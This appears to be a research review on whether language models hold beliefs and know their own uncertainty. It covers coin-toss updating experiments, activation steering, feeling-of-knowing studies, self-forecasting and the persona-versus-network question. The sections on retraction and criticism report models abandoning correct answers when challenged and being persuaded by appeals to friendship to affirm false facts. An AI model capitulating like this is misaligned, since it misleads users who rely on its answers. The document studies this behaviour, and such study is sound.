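The study covered nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts contained a record of the coin tosses in order, and others contained a summary with only the numbers of heads and tails. Other prompts gave a probability of heads, either as a report from a source with a stated track record or as an assumption the model was instructed to make. The researchers also steered the activations of some of the smaller models.

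They then asked for either the expected number of heads in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss. An ideal observer would treat a record of the tosses and its summary as the same evidence and answer both questions from the same posterior.

### The same evidence with different weights

In one test, the researchers paired records and summaries of 64 tosses that had led a model to nearly the same next-toss estimate, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In four of the six smaller models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after a summary as after a record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after a record. Only Qwen3-32B's estimate moved about as far after one as after the other, but not when the model was asked for the expected number of heads.

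The table shows what 64 tosses were worth in five of the models:

| Model | Record, expected heads | Summary, expected heads | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

The nine models treated 64 tosses as if they were 20 to 53 tosses when given a record, and 9 to 151 when given a summary. The weights differed from 64 by an average factor of 2.1 in the six smaller models and 2.5 in the three largest, so size did not help. When asked about the next toss, the largest models gave a record and its summary similar weights, but both were less than half the correct weight. By contrast, *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger models revise the probabilities of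 statements more coherently, though it did not measure how many observations a belief is worth.

Some of these weights average very different answers. When Qwen3-235B had to give the expected number of heads from a summary and 16 new tosses, 74 percent of its answers repeated the summary's proportion, while many of the others took the new tosses into account. Its weight of 100 therefore doesn't describe one steady belief that is slightly too firm.

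Layout also affected how much Llama-3.1-8B updated on new tosses. Sixteen new tosses had no effect on the next-toss probability when they continued the line of a 64-toss record, but almost twice the effect they should have had when they were on a new line. The question could also change how much weight the model gave a source's report. Llama did not revise a reported probability at all when predicting the number of heads in 100 tosses, but it gave the same report the weight of 54 tosses when predicting the next toss.

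The question may matter partly because of how models are trained. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) points out that next-token training doesn't require a model to give the same claim the same probability in different contexts. Suppose that 70 percent of formal texts affirm a claim and 70 percent of casual texts deny it. The best predictor gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in formal text and 0.3 in casual text. Both predictions are correct, but they don't form a single belief about the claim. This argument is about the content of beliefs, but the weight of a belief could vary between contexts for the same reason.

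Three proprietary models came closer to the right weight. Gemini 4 Argon treated 64 tosses as if they were 58 to 64, whether it was given a record or a summary, and Claude Opus 5.5 treated them as 66. GPT-6 Sol treated them as 67 to 72 when given a record but as 39 to 49 when given a summary. Claude Opus 5.5 can always reason before it answers, and did so on 98 percent of the prompts, while the other two ran with reasoning switched off. Larger size brought no gain among the nine open models, but this may not hold for the strongest current models.

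### An answer without its evidence

Li, Wu and colleagues propose that the open models re-estimate an answer each time from the text they attend to, rather than keeping a count of the evidence behind a belief. In their account, this re-estimation determines how much weight the belief has.

Some of the evidence comes from steering experiments. The researchers subtracted the average activations for records with 25 percent heads from those for records with 75 percent heads, and added the difference once at the end of a 16-toss record. In Llama-3.1-8B, this shifted the prediction about as much as a real difference between records would. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 percent of that shift remained, compared with 42 percent of the shift produced by real records. The steered shift did not fade after a neutral passage about a town library, so the new tosses removed it, not the added text alone.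 Qwen3-8B behaved similarly. In Qwen3.8-27B, where most layers carry a running state forward instead of attending to all the earlier text, the steered shift lasted at least as long as one produced by real records.

The researchers also tried to increase a record's weight by changing the model's activations. In Llama, a 64-toss record had the weight of 17 tosses, and an 8-toss record had the weight of about 5. Adding the difference between the two records' average activations to the short record's activations left its weight between 3 and 5. Copying in activations from the last positions of the long record did not raise the weight either.

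In another experiment, they blocked positions after a 64-toss record from attending to its first 48 tosses. The weight fell from 14 to 4, and the record's influence on the current prediction fell to about a third. Those positions could still attend to the vectors for the last 16 tosses, which the network had computed with access to the earlier tosses. If those vectors had contained a running count, more of the weight should have remained.

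This is good evidence that Llama relies on rereading. It is weaker evidence that no internal count exists, because the blocking reduced content and weight together. Simple steering might also miss a count that is spread over many positions or lies along a curve, as the means did in the experiments on number lists. The researchers fixed seven predictions before they ran three of the larger models. The predictions that the form of the evidence and the question affect weight held in five of six cases, but those about the exact pattern held in only three of the eight cases the researchers could evaluate.

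A transformer also has little need to keep a running count while the record is still in its context. The models seem to carry forward an answer without its evidence, but the evidence remains available to them in the record. They fail to turn that evidence into a consistent weight.

### Does a written count belong to the model?

Three Qwen models weighted the tosses almost correctly when they reasoned in writing before answering. They gave 64 tosses the weight that 58 to 67 should have, whether the tosses came as a record or a summary. After new tosses, each model added the old and new counts and calculated a proportion from the total in 94 to 99 percent of its reasoning texts.

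The answers also followed the models' miscounts. Qwen3-32B once counted 26 heads in a record that had 27, and answered 41 percent instead of 42. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount should have changed Qwen3.8-27B's answer, the answer matched the count the model had written.

The written count thus serves the same purpose as an internal count would. One could argue that it is part of the model's own belief, as a shop's ledger is part of how the shopkeeper knows what customers owe. But the reasoning mainly adds the arithmetic that combines old and new evidence. A summary also puts the old counts in the text, and the models used them badly when they answered directly.

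The written count does not show that the model has a self-model, for two reasons. The count is in the text, where any reader could use it, so it does not meet Lindsey's requirement that a self-report depend on an internal state through processing inside the network. It also represents the number of coin tosses, not the model's uncertainty. A model that wrote "sixteen more tosses should move my estimate a fifth of the way towards their proportion" would be closer to describing itself, but a reader could work that out too.

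Written reasoning also helps less when some of the evidence can't be counted, such as a reported probability. When a source reported a probability before 16 new tosses, the models used several different rules. Qwen3.8-27B ignored the report in 54 percent of its reasoning texts and usually combined it with the tosses in the rest. The three models gave the report an average weight of between 3 and 9 tosses, but each average combines answers reached by different rules.

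### Learning a fact without learning that one knows it

A belief about oneself also needs to change when training changes the model. Psychologists use the term "feeling of knowing" for a person's sense that they could answer a question. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, measured a counterpart by asking models whether they could answer a question correctly:

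score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

They fine-tuned seven models on factual questions and answers. Accuracy rose in all seven, by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC of the self-judgments fell in six. The largest fall was in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.739 to 0.519, close to chance. The other five falls were below 0.05, and two of them were in models whose judgments were already close to chance before fine-tuning.

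There are two ways this could happen. The self-judgment might stay the same while the knowledge changes, like a fuel gauge that doesn't move when someone fills the tank, or the training might damage the self-judgment itself. Suppose that Qwen2.5-3B had kept its old judgments, and that the questions it newly learned to answer had looked to it like the ones it still got wrong. Accuracy rose from 39 to 51 percent, so the AUROC should have been about:

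(39 × 0.739 + 12 × 0.5) / 51 = 0.68

The actual figure of 0.519 is much lower than the calculated one, so the training probably damaged this model's self-judgment. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same calculation gives 0.70, close to the actual 0.68, so outdated judgments could explain most of its fall.

The effect was larger in a second experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy on the trivia questions used in training rose from 68 to 87 percent, while the AUROC of its self-judgments fell from 0.70 to 0.46. But the training harmed more than the model's self-judgment, since accuracy on new trivia questions also fell, from 67 to 55 percent.

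Fu and colleagues repaired the damage by training self-judgment separately, after the models had learned the new facts. All seven models then judged their own knowledge better than they had before the first training, and they kept most of their gains in accuracy. However, the second training used labels showing which questions the updated model could answer, so the models learned what they now knew from the labels.

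Fu and colleagues also corrupted the name in a question and restored the network's original activations one layer at a time. Restoring layers about two-thirds of the way through the network recovered the yes-or-no judgment most strongly. Earlier research found that factual recall depends most on layers about a third of the way through. This difference is consistent with the network forming the judgment after it retrieves facts, though a late signal could also reflect choosing between "yes" and "no".

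The fourth of the five tests requires a representation of uncertainty to follow what the particular network knows. Changing what these models knew did not reliably update their judgments of their own knowledge. But in the earlier experiment with fictional events, a small model trained to report its knowledge did so better for facts it had recently learned. Similarly, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain their own behaviour continued to track it as it drifted, even though the training labels for the explanations stayed the same. A network can therefore learn to connect its self-reports to its changing state, but ordinary fine-tuning does not guarantee this.

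### Withdrawn reasons and criticism

A belief can also rest on several reasons, so losing one doesn't always change the conclusion. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) asked a model to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate A had 7 points, B had 9 and C had 5, and B also had priority. After the model chose B, the researchers withdrew the statement that B had priority. B was still the right choice because it had the highest score. In other versions, the retraction changed the right choice.

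All ten open models in the study answered correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards, they were correct 93.1 percent of the time when the answer should change, but only 46.7 percent when it should stay the same. When a short written explanation preceded the answer, these figures were 91.8 and 74.5 percent. Telling the models to consider the remaining evidence helped much less.

The models may have taken the withdrawal as a hint that their answer was wrong, which is often a reasonable guess in ordinary conversation. Some of their explanations seemed to treat the withdrawal as disqualifying the candidate who had lost priority. In either case, the models treated the loss of a reason for a conclusion as evidence against it.

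Park and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed to look at the evidence again. On two sets of logic problems, the models reported less need to do so when the answer should stay the same, but they made more mistakes in those cases. Their reports were therefore a poor guide to where they should reconsider.

Criticism from others has a similar effect. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. The model then received advice attributed to another language model with a stated accuracy, and answered again. The second prompt either showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".

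If c is the model's confidence in its first answer and r is the adviser's accuracy, Bayes' rule gives this confidence after the adviser disagrees:

c(1 − r) / [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

With c = 0.8 and r = 0.7, confidence should fall to 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, that would lower confidence to 0.37, and the model would change its answer. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence rose by only about 1.1 times the correct amount.

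An adviser who is right 50 percent of the time on a two-way question gives no information. Yet Gemma usually switched to that adviser's answer unless it was more than about 77 percent confident in its own. When the adviser was right 70 percent of the time, Gemma usually switched unless its confidence was above 96 percent, though it should have switched only when its confidence was below 70 percent.

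Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect, making Gemma less likely to change it. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1 percent of the time when it could see the first one and 32.5 percent when it could not. Just seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 21 percentage points. To check whether the model was only copying what it saw, Kumaran and colleagues gave it an easy task and sometimes showed it a wrong answer as its own. It changed 74.5 percent of the wrong answers and 8.8 percent of its real ones, so its response still depended on the question.

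*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in identical answers attributed to either the model or the user, which the studies of Gemma's verdicts had not done. Across six open models, confidence was up to 26 percent higher when the conversation presented an answer as the model's own rather than the user's. Useful self-knowledge would make confidence more accurate, but in these tests models were better calibrated when the answer was presented as the user's.

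Models can also change their stated beliefs without receiving any evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) persuaded some models to accept that Barcelona is the capital of Spain by appealing to friendship and trust. Models from February 2026 sometimes resisted for longer than their predecessors from October 2025, but none of the five facts tested held up every time. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that stated confidence tends to decline before a model changes its mind. That decline could warn an observer, but it does not show that the model expects to change its mind.

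### Can a model forecast its own updating?

An ideal observer expects its next change in belief to be zero on average. This is the martingale property, which *Martingale Score* (2025) uses as a standard for reasoning. The observer can still predict how large the change will be. For example, the next toss of a coin will move its estimate of the chance of heads by 0.1 if it has seen one head in two tosses, and by about 0.01 if it has seen twenty in forty. The last of the five experiments tests whether a model represents how much its own beliefs will change.

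No published study seems to have directly tested whether a model keeps track of how its beliefs should change, and Li, Wu and colleagues list it as an open question. The closest result is in *Me, Myself, and π*, where GPT-5.2 predicted, without written reasoning, which option it would choose in an ethical dilemma after reasoning. These predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were.

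That is a forecast of a later opinion, but the model received no new evidence in between. The request for a prediction may also have led it to consider the dilemma more carefully. In Qwen3-32B, the request spread the model's attention over more of the text, and copying this attention pattern into a run without the request accounted for about 24 percent of the change in its answer. The model may therefore have given a better first answer without knowing what its later one would be.

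Other researchers ask models how a different prompt would have changed their answer. Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a short piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how such edits would affect their own behaviour, and the training improved their predictions in new settings. The researchers do not claim that the models introspect.

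*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models without such training struggle to name the smallest change to an input that would reverse their decision, and that prompting them to predict their own response doesn't help much.

A good forecast would also have to be better than an outsider's. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behaviour from records of their past behaviour. Their predictions correlated with what they did at 0.19 on average, compared with 0.28 for those of another model, Claude Sonnet 4, that read the same records.

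The missing experiment needs a model, such as Gemma-3-27B, that updates differently from an ideal observer. Li, Wu and colleagues gave Gemma records and summaries of 64 tosses that led to the same estimate, then added 16 tosses with either 75 or 25 percent heads. Its estimates after 75 percent heads and after 25 percent heads differed by 0.15 when it had been given a record and by 0.24 when it had been given a summary. An ideal observer's estimates would differ by 0.10 in both cases.

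Before showing the model the new tosses, researchers could ask it how far apart those two estimates would be, without letting it reason in writing. A model that represented only the evidence about the coin would answer 0.10 both times, while one that represented its own updating would answer 0.15 and 0.24. The question should not list the hypothetical tosses, because the model could then treat them as real evidence and report the result. Researchers could also try to predict the two figures with a probe on the activations, which would not require the model to describe itself.

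Two controls would be necessary. First, a near-copy of the model, given the same text and the same record of past updates, should predict the model's updating less well than the model itself does. Second, researchers should change the belief's weight without changing the text, for example by blocking attention to part of the record, as they did in Llama. If the model's forecast then changed by the right amount before any new toss, it would have to depend on the model's internal state.

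## Are the beliefs the network's own, or those of the character it writes?

Even a correct forecast of this kind would be written in a character's voice. A chatbot replies as an assistant in a dialogue, and the same network can also write as a nervous student or a boastful expert. It learned to do this from the writing of many people who disagreed with one another. When it writes "I'm not sure", the words may describe the network's own uncertainty, the character's, or both.

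### One network, many authors

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that a language model predicts text partly by inferring the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote it. These inferences shape what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions shape what they say.

To illustrate this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of author. A third of the authors believe one set of statements, A, and a third believe a different set, B. The rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has one unnamed author. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 ten-statement articles. The network then generated articles of all three kinds in roughly equal numbers, and a linear probe identified the type of author from the network's activations at the fifth statement with 98 percent accuracy.

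An ideal reader could hardly do better. If A and B are equally large and don't overlap, an author who believes everything has a 1/32 chance of picking five statements in a row from A, and the same chance for B. The reader goes wrong only in these cases, which make up 1/3 × 2/32 of the total, or about 2 percent. Andreas could also choose which author the network wrote as. When it started from the average activations for A articles, it wrote as an A author 89 percent of the time.

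Andreas concludes that this network as a whole has no coherent belief about its small world, because its articles contradict one another. He argues that the same holds for real language models, and that beliefs would belong only to the writers a model represents in a particular text. But real writers agree about a great deal, while nothing in the encyclopedia favours A over B. Knowing that Paris is in France helps a network predict what almost all of them write, so it would be useful to store the fact in a form that many characters can share.

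In one of Andreas's examples, GPT-3 wrote that a character named Pat, who had never seen the demonstration, expected a bowling ball to fall faster than a leaf in a vacuum, and then added that Pat was wrong. The correction might come from the network's own belief, or it might only be what a knowledgeable narrator would write.

### Role-play without an actor

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a chatbot as playing a character that the prompt introduces and the conversation develops. The model behaves as if it kept a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far and narrowed it with each new line, whereas an actor settles on one character in advance. This resembles a posterior in which the hidden variable is the speaker.

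Their example is the game of twenty questions. The model says it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions and then reveals the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The model had never picked an object, so the claim to have thought of one was true only of the character.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that it is "role-play all the way down". In their view, the network has no beliefs of its own, not even simulated ones. If a model trained before the 2022 World Cup final still says that France are the champions, it is playing a well-informed person in 2018. Shanahan later noted in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) that this framing lets people use anthropomorphic language "with a degree of impunity".

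The 2023 paper is about base models, and further training can tie the assistant more closely to the network. Ferrando and colleagues found that the base model already had a signal for unknown names, and that chat training made refusals depend on it. When Park, Meyerson and colleagues rewarded models for accurate reports of what they knew, they were in effect selecting for an assistant that claims to know what the network can recall. Such an assistant might still be a character, like an actor playing themselves, but its uncertainty would carry information about the network. Shanahan and colleagues also mention a simple solution to the problem in twenty questions, which is for the model to write the object down where the user can't see it. Models that reason before answering can do this.

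### A self made on request

The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach also thinks that a chatbot's self is simulated, but he says the same of human selves. In a 2024 interview on the podcast Manifold, he described the self as "a virtual person, a story that your mind tells itself". In his view, the brain models what it would be like to be a single agent because this helps trillions of cells act together.

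A language model has no body to coordinate. In *On Constructing Reality with Joscha Bach*, an interview by Ashtari and McElhone, Bach said that a system that only observes doesn't need to learn that it is an agent. But a model trained on text about many agents can emulate one when prompted, and the chat partner it emulates is produced within the conversation and is not the full network. On Manifold, he suggested that a language model needs the mechanisms behind human self-reports only when it has to simulate someone who makes such reports.

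If Bach is right, a network might have a self-model while it answers questions about its mental states but not while it translates a recipe. Researchers looking for a self-model would have to use prompts that elicit one. They would also have to check what the network reports about itself, because a simulated self can be fictional. Bach gives the example of a Google chatbot that told the engineer Blake Lemoine that it meditated for hours and described how it perceived the room while meditating. It could not perceive the room, so Bach sees reason to suspect that it made up the rest too.

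In Jim Rutt's interview *EP 334 Worldviews*, Bach said that "to be real means to be implemented", and that the human self is real to the degree that it is a causal pattern that drives behaviour. A chatbot's simulated self could meet that standard just by affecting its answers. For the network to have a model of itself, the simulation must also match the network's own states. Bach told Ashtari and McElhone that being in a state is different from knowing that one is in it, which takes a second representation.

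### The milk in Noor's pitcher

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested whether networks internally distinguish a fact from a character's belief about it. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. A statement about what the pitcher contains follows the story. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes on single attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor would believe it.

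Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. For most heads, they did no better than chance at predicting Noor's belief, but on a group of heads in the middle layers they were more than 80 percent accurate. Noor believes the true statement if she saw the swap and the false one if she didn't, so a weighted sum of "the statement is true" and "Noor saw the swap" can get at most three of the four cases right, or 75 percent. These heads therefore seem to have combined the two facts, as Othello-GPT combines a disc's colour with whose turn it is, though their accuracy was only slightly above that limit.

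The model used this information badly. Choosing between two options, Mistral was right about the character's belief in only 33 percent of the stories where the character was mistaken. Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads towards the combination "the character believes it, and it is false". Accuracy on these stories rose to 66 percent, while accuracy on stories where the character was not mistaken fell from 95 to 85 percent. Steering in random directions had almost no effect. The directions used for the belief questions also helped somewhat with questions about what the character would do next.

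In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, steering raised accuracy on the false-belief stories from 47 to 74 percent, but the share of stories it got right in both versions rose only from 37 to 38 percent, so the steering may mostly have made one kind of answer more likely. In Mistral that share rose from 31 to 58 percent, which is better evidence that the representation contributes to reasoning about the character.

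Zhu and colleagues interpret the truth probe as reading the model's own belief, but the pitcher exists only in the story, so the probe's target was the view of an all-knowing narrator. To isolate the network's belief, researchers would need to use stories that the network misunderstands and check whether the heads follow the truth or the network's mistake. Later work has focused on how models track beliefs. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes that they look back to information about characters' beliefs earlier in the text.

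### Sixteen questions, one belief

Another approach is to ask whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict what it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. The unknown fact was whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, or which of two conditions in a social science experiment had the higher average result. Three questions asked how likely this was, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet.

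Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single degree of belief, z, lies behind all 16 answers. In the version of their formula for decisions with a stated threshold t, leaving out a constant:

odds of acting = (odds of z ÷ odds of t)^β

The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and β measures how sharply the decision depends on the belief. A bet that wins two points or loses one is worth taking when the probability of winning is above the threshold of 1/3. With β = 4, a model with a belief of 1/2 would accept this bet 94 percent of the time, and one with a belief of 1/4 would accept it 16 percent of the time.

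They inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, the R² was about 0.6 to 0.9. It was still about 0.6 to 0.8 for decisions whose wording or domain they had not used to fit the formula. Adding a second hidden number for each case did not detectably improve the predictions. Weaker models were much less predictable, and their answers often implied a higher threshold of certainty for a bet than for an equivalent decision described in other words.

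Capable models therefore behave as if they had a stable degree of belief about each case, but this does not show whether the belief is the network's or the character's. All 16 answers depend on the same medical record or game transcript, so the belief inferred from a different capable model might predict them nearly as well. The beliefs are also about the patient or the game, and a model could hold them consistently without representing itself.

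A further experiment compared the network with a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case five separate times. They then continued from each of these reasoning texts several times, asking for a probability. For each case, they calculated how much of the variation in the answers came from the reasoning text:

share = variance between texts / (variance between texts + variance within texts)

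The share was typically about 0.5, as it would be if, for example, the standard deviation were 10 percentage points both among the average answers after different texts and among repeated answers after the same text. Answers given after one text still helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same text as the decisions.

So some of what a model believes about a case belongs to the network, and some depends on the reasoning in one conversation. The share covers only differences within a case, so it doesn't measure how large those differences are compared with what the conversations have in common.

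### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

If a speaker in a text has beliefs, the speaker's sincere assertions should express them. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that a person can't sensibly assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves may be true. Someone who asserts that it is raining presents themselves as believing it. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models connect asserting something with believing it.

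Researchers asked 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, whether it makes sense for Robin to say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Overall, the models accepted such sentences more often than plain contradictions and less often than ordinary sentences, as people do. In another version, Robin reads the first half aloud from a worksheet and then adds the second half as a comment. This change raised acceptance by 53 percentage points when the models reasoned in writing and by 40 when they didn't, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary sentence. The models' judgements therefore depend on whether Robin is vouching for the claim.

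Zheng and colleagues then checked whether these judgements come from reasoning about Robin's beliefs. They asked the models what Robin would say in each of 12 situations and, separately, which situations could explain each sentence. In one situation, Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes it isn't. Most models predicted that Robin would say it isn't safe. Yet many accepted the same situation as an explanation for why someone would say "It is safe, but I don't believe it is".

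Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned in writing. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models learned the paradox "as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers". Some mismatch may be reasonable, because even if people rarely say a sentence in a common situation, that situation can still explain why someone said it. But Zheng and colleagues' conclusion fits a 2025 study they cite, in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues found that language models can't reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact.

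Robin is a character, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model's own assertions express its own beliefs. Gemma came close to uttering Moore's sentence when it answered a trivia question and then judged the answer wrong. But the prompt had required an answer, so Gemma's answer was more like a guess than an assertion. Gemma also declined more questions after researchers steered it towards low confidence, which is better, though not conclusive, evidence of a link between its assertions and its beliefs.

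### Three possible owners

A belief could belong to the network with its fixed parameters, to a single conversation, or to a persona that the network adopts. Smolin and Wilder take these three candidates from recent philosophical work by David Chalmers, by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, and by Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin. Chalmers frames the problem as identifying what people are talking to when they talk to a language model.

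Goldstein and Lederman describe interpretationism, the view that a system has certain beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them and is rational predicts its actions well enough. On this view, we can compare the candidates by how well attributing beliefs to each predicts behaviour. The branching experiment gives some reason to attribute beliefs to both the network and the conversation. There would also be reason to attribute them to a persona if answers stayed consistent across conversations with that persona and changed when the network switched to another.

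Beckmann and Butlin connect the question to persona vectors, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to character traits. Researchers could add or remove a persona's vector and test which beliefs change with it. The beliefs may also have no single owner. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that questions about representation apply first to the language model, and questions about dispositions to act apply first to the chatbot built on it.

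What a self-model would have to represent depends on whether the beliefs belong to the network or to the character. If they belong to the network, the self-model must represent what the network can recall from its parameters, and how reliably. It should change with training but stay the same whichever character is speaking. The closest case so far is the small model that learned to report which fictional events it had been taught.

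A conversation's self-model would instead have to represent how firmly the evidence and reasoning in that conversation support the current answer, including the weight of the belief. Two conversations with the same network could then have different self-models. Concept injection shows that their internal states can differ even when the text is the same. Each self-model would end with its conversation, but the self-model claim doesn't require a lasting subject.

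A persona's self-model would represent the character's uncertainty and should return whenever the character does. This is the hardest case to establish, because a network may represent the assistant's doubts in the same way as Noor's, and its representation of Noor is clearly not a self-model. A reliable connection between the assistant's doubts and what the network can do could set the assistant apart.

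Researchers could look for that connection by varying the role and the network's knowledge independently. If the network writes as a child who has never heard of France, the child should be unsure what its capital is, even though the network knows. If it writes as a wizard who claims to know everything, the wizard should be sure of his answer about an obscure fact that the network never learned. A representation of the network's own uncertainty would depend on whether the network knows the answer, whichever role it is writing, while a representation of the character's uncertainty would depend on the role. Steering the representation of the network's own uncertainty should change how often the ordinary assistant hedges, but leave the child just as ignorant of France.
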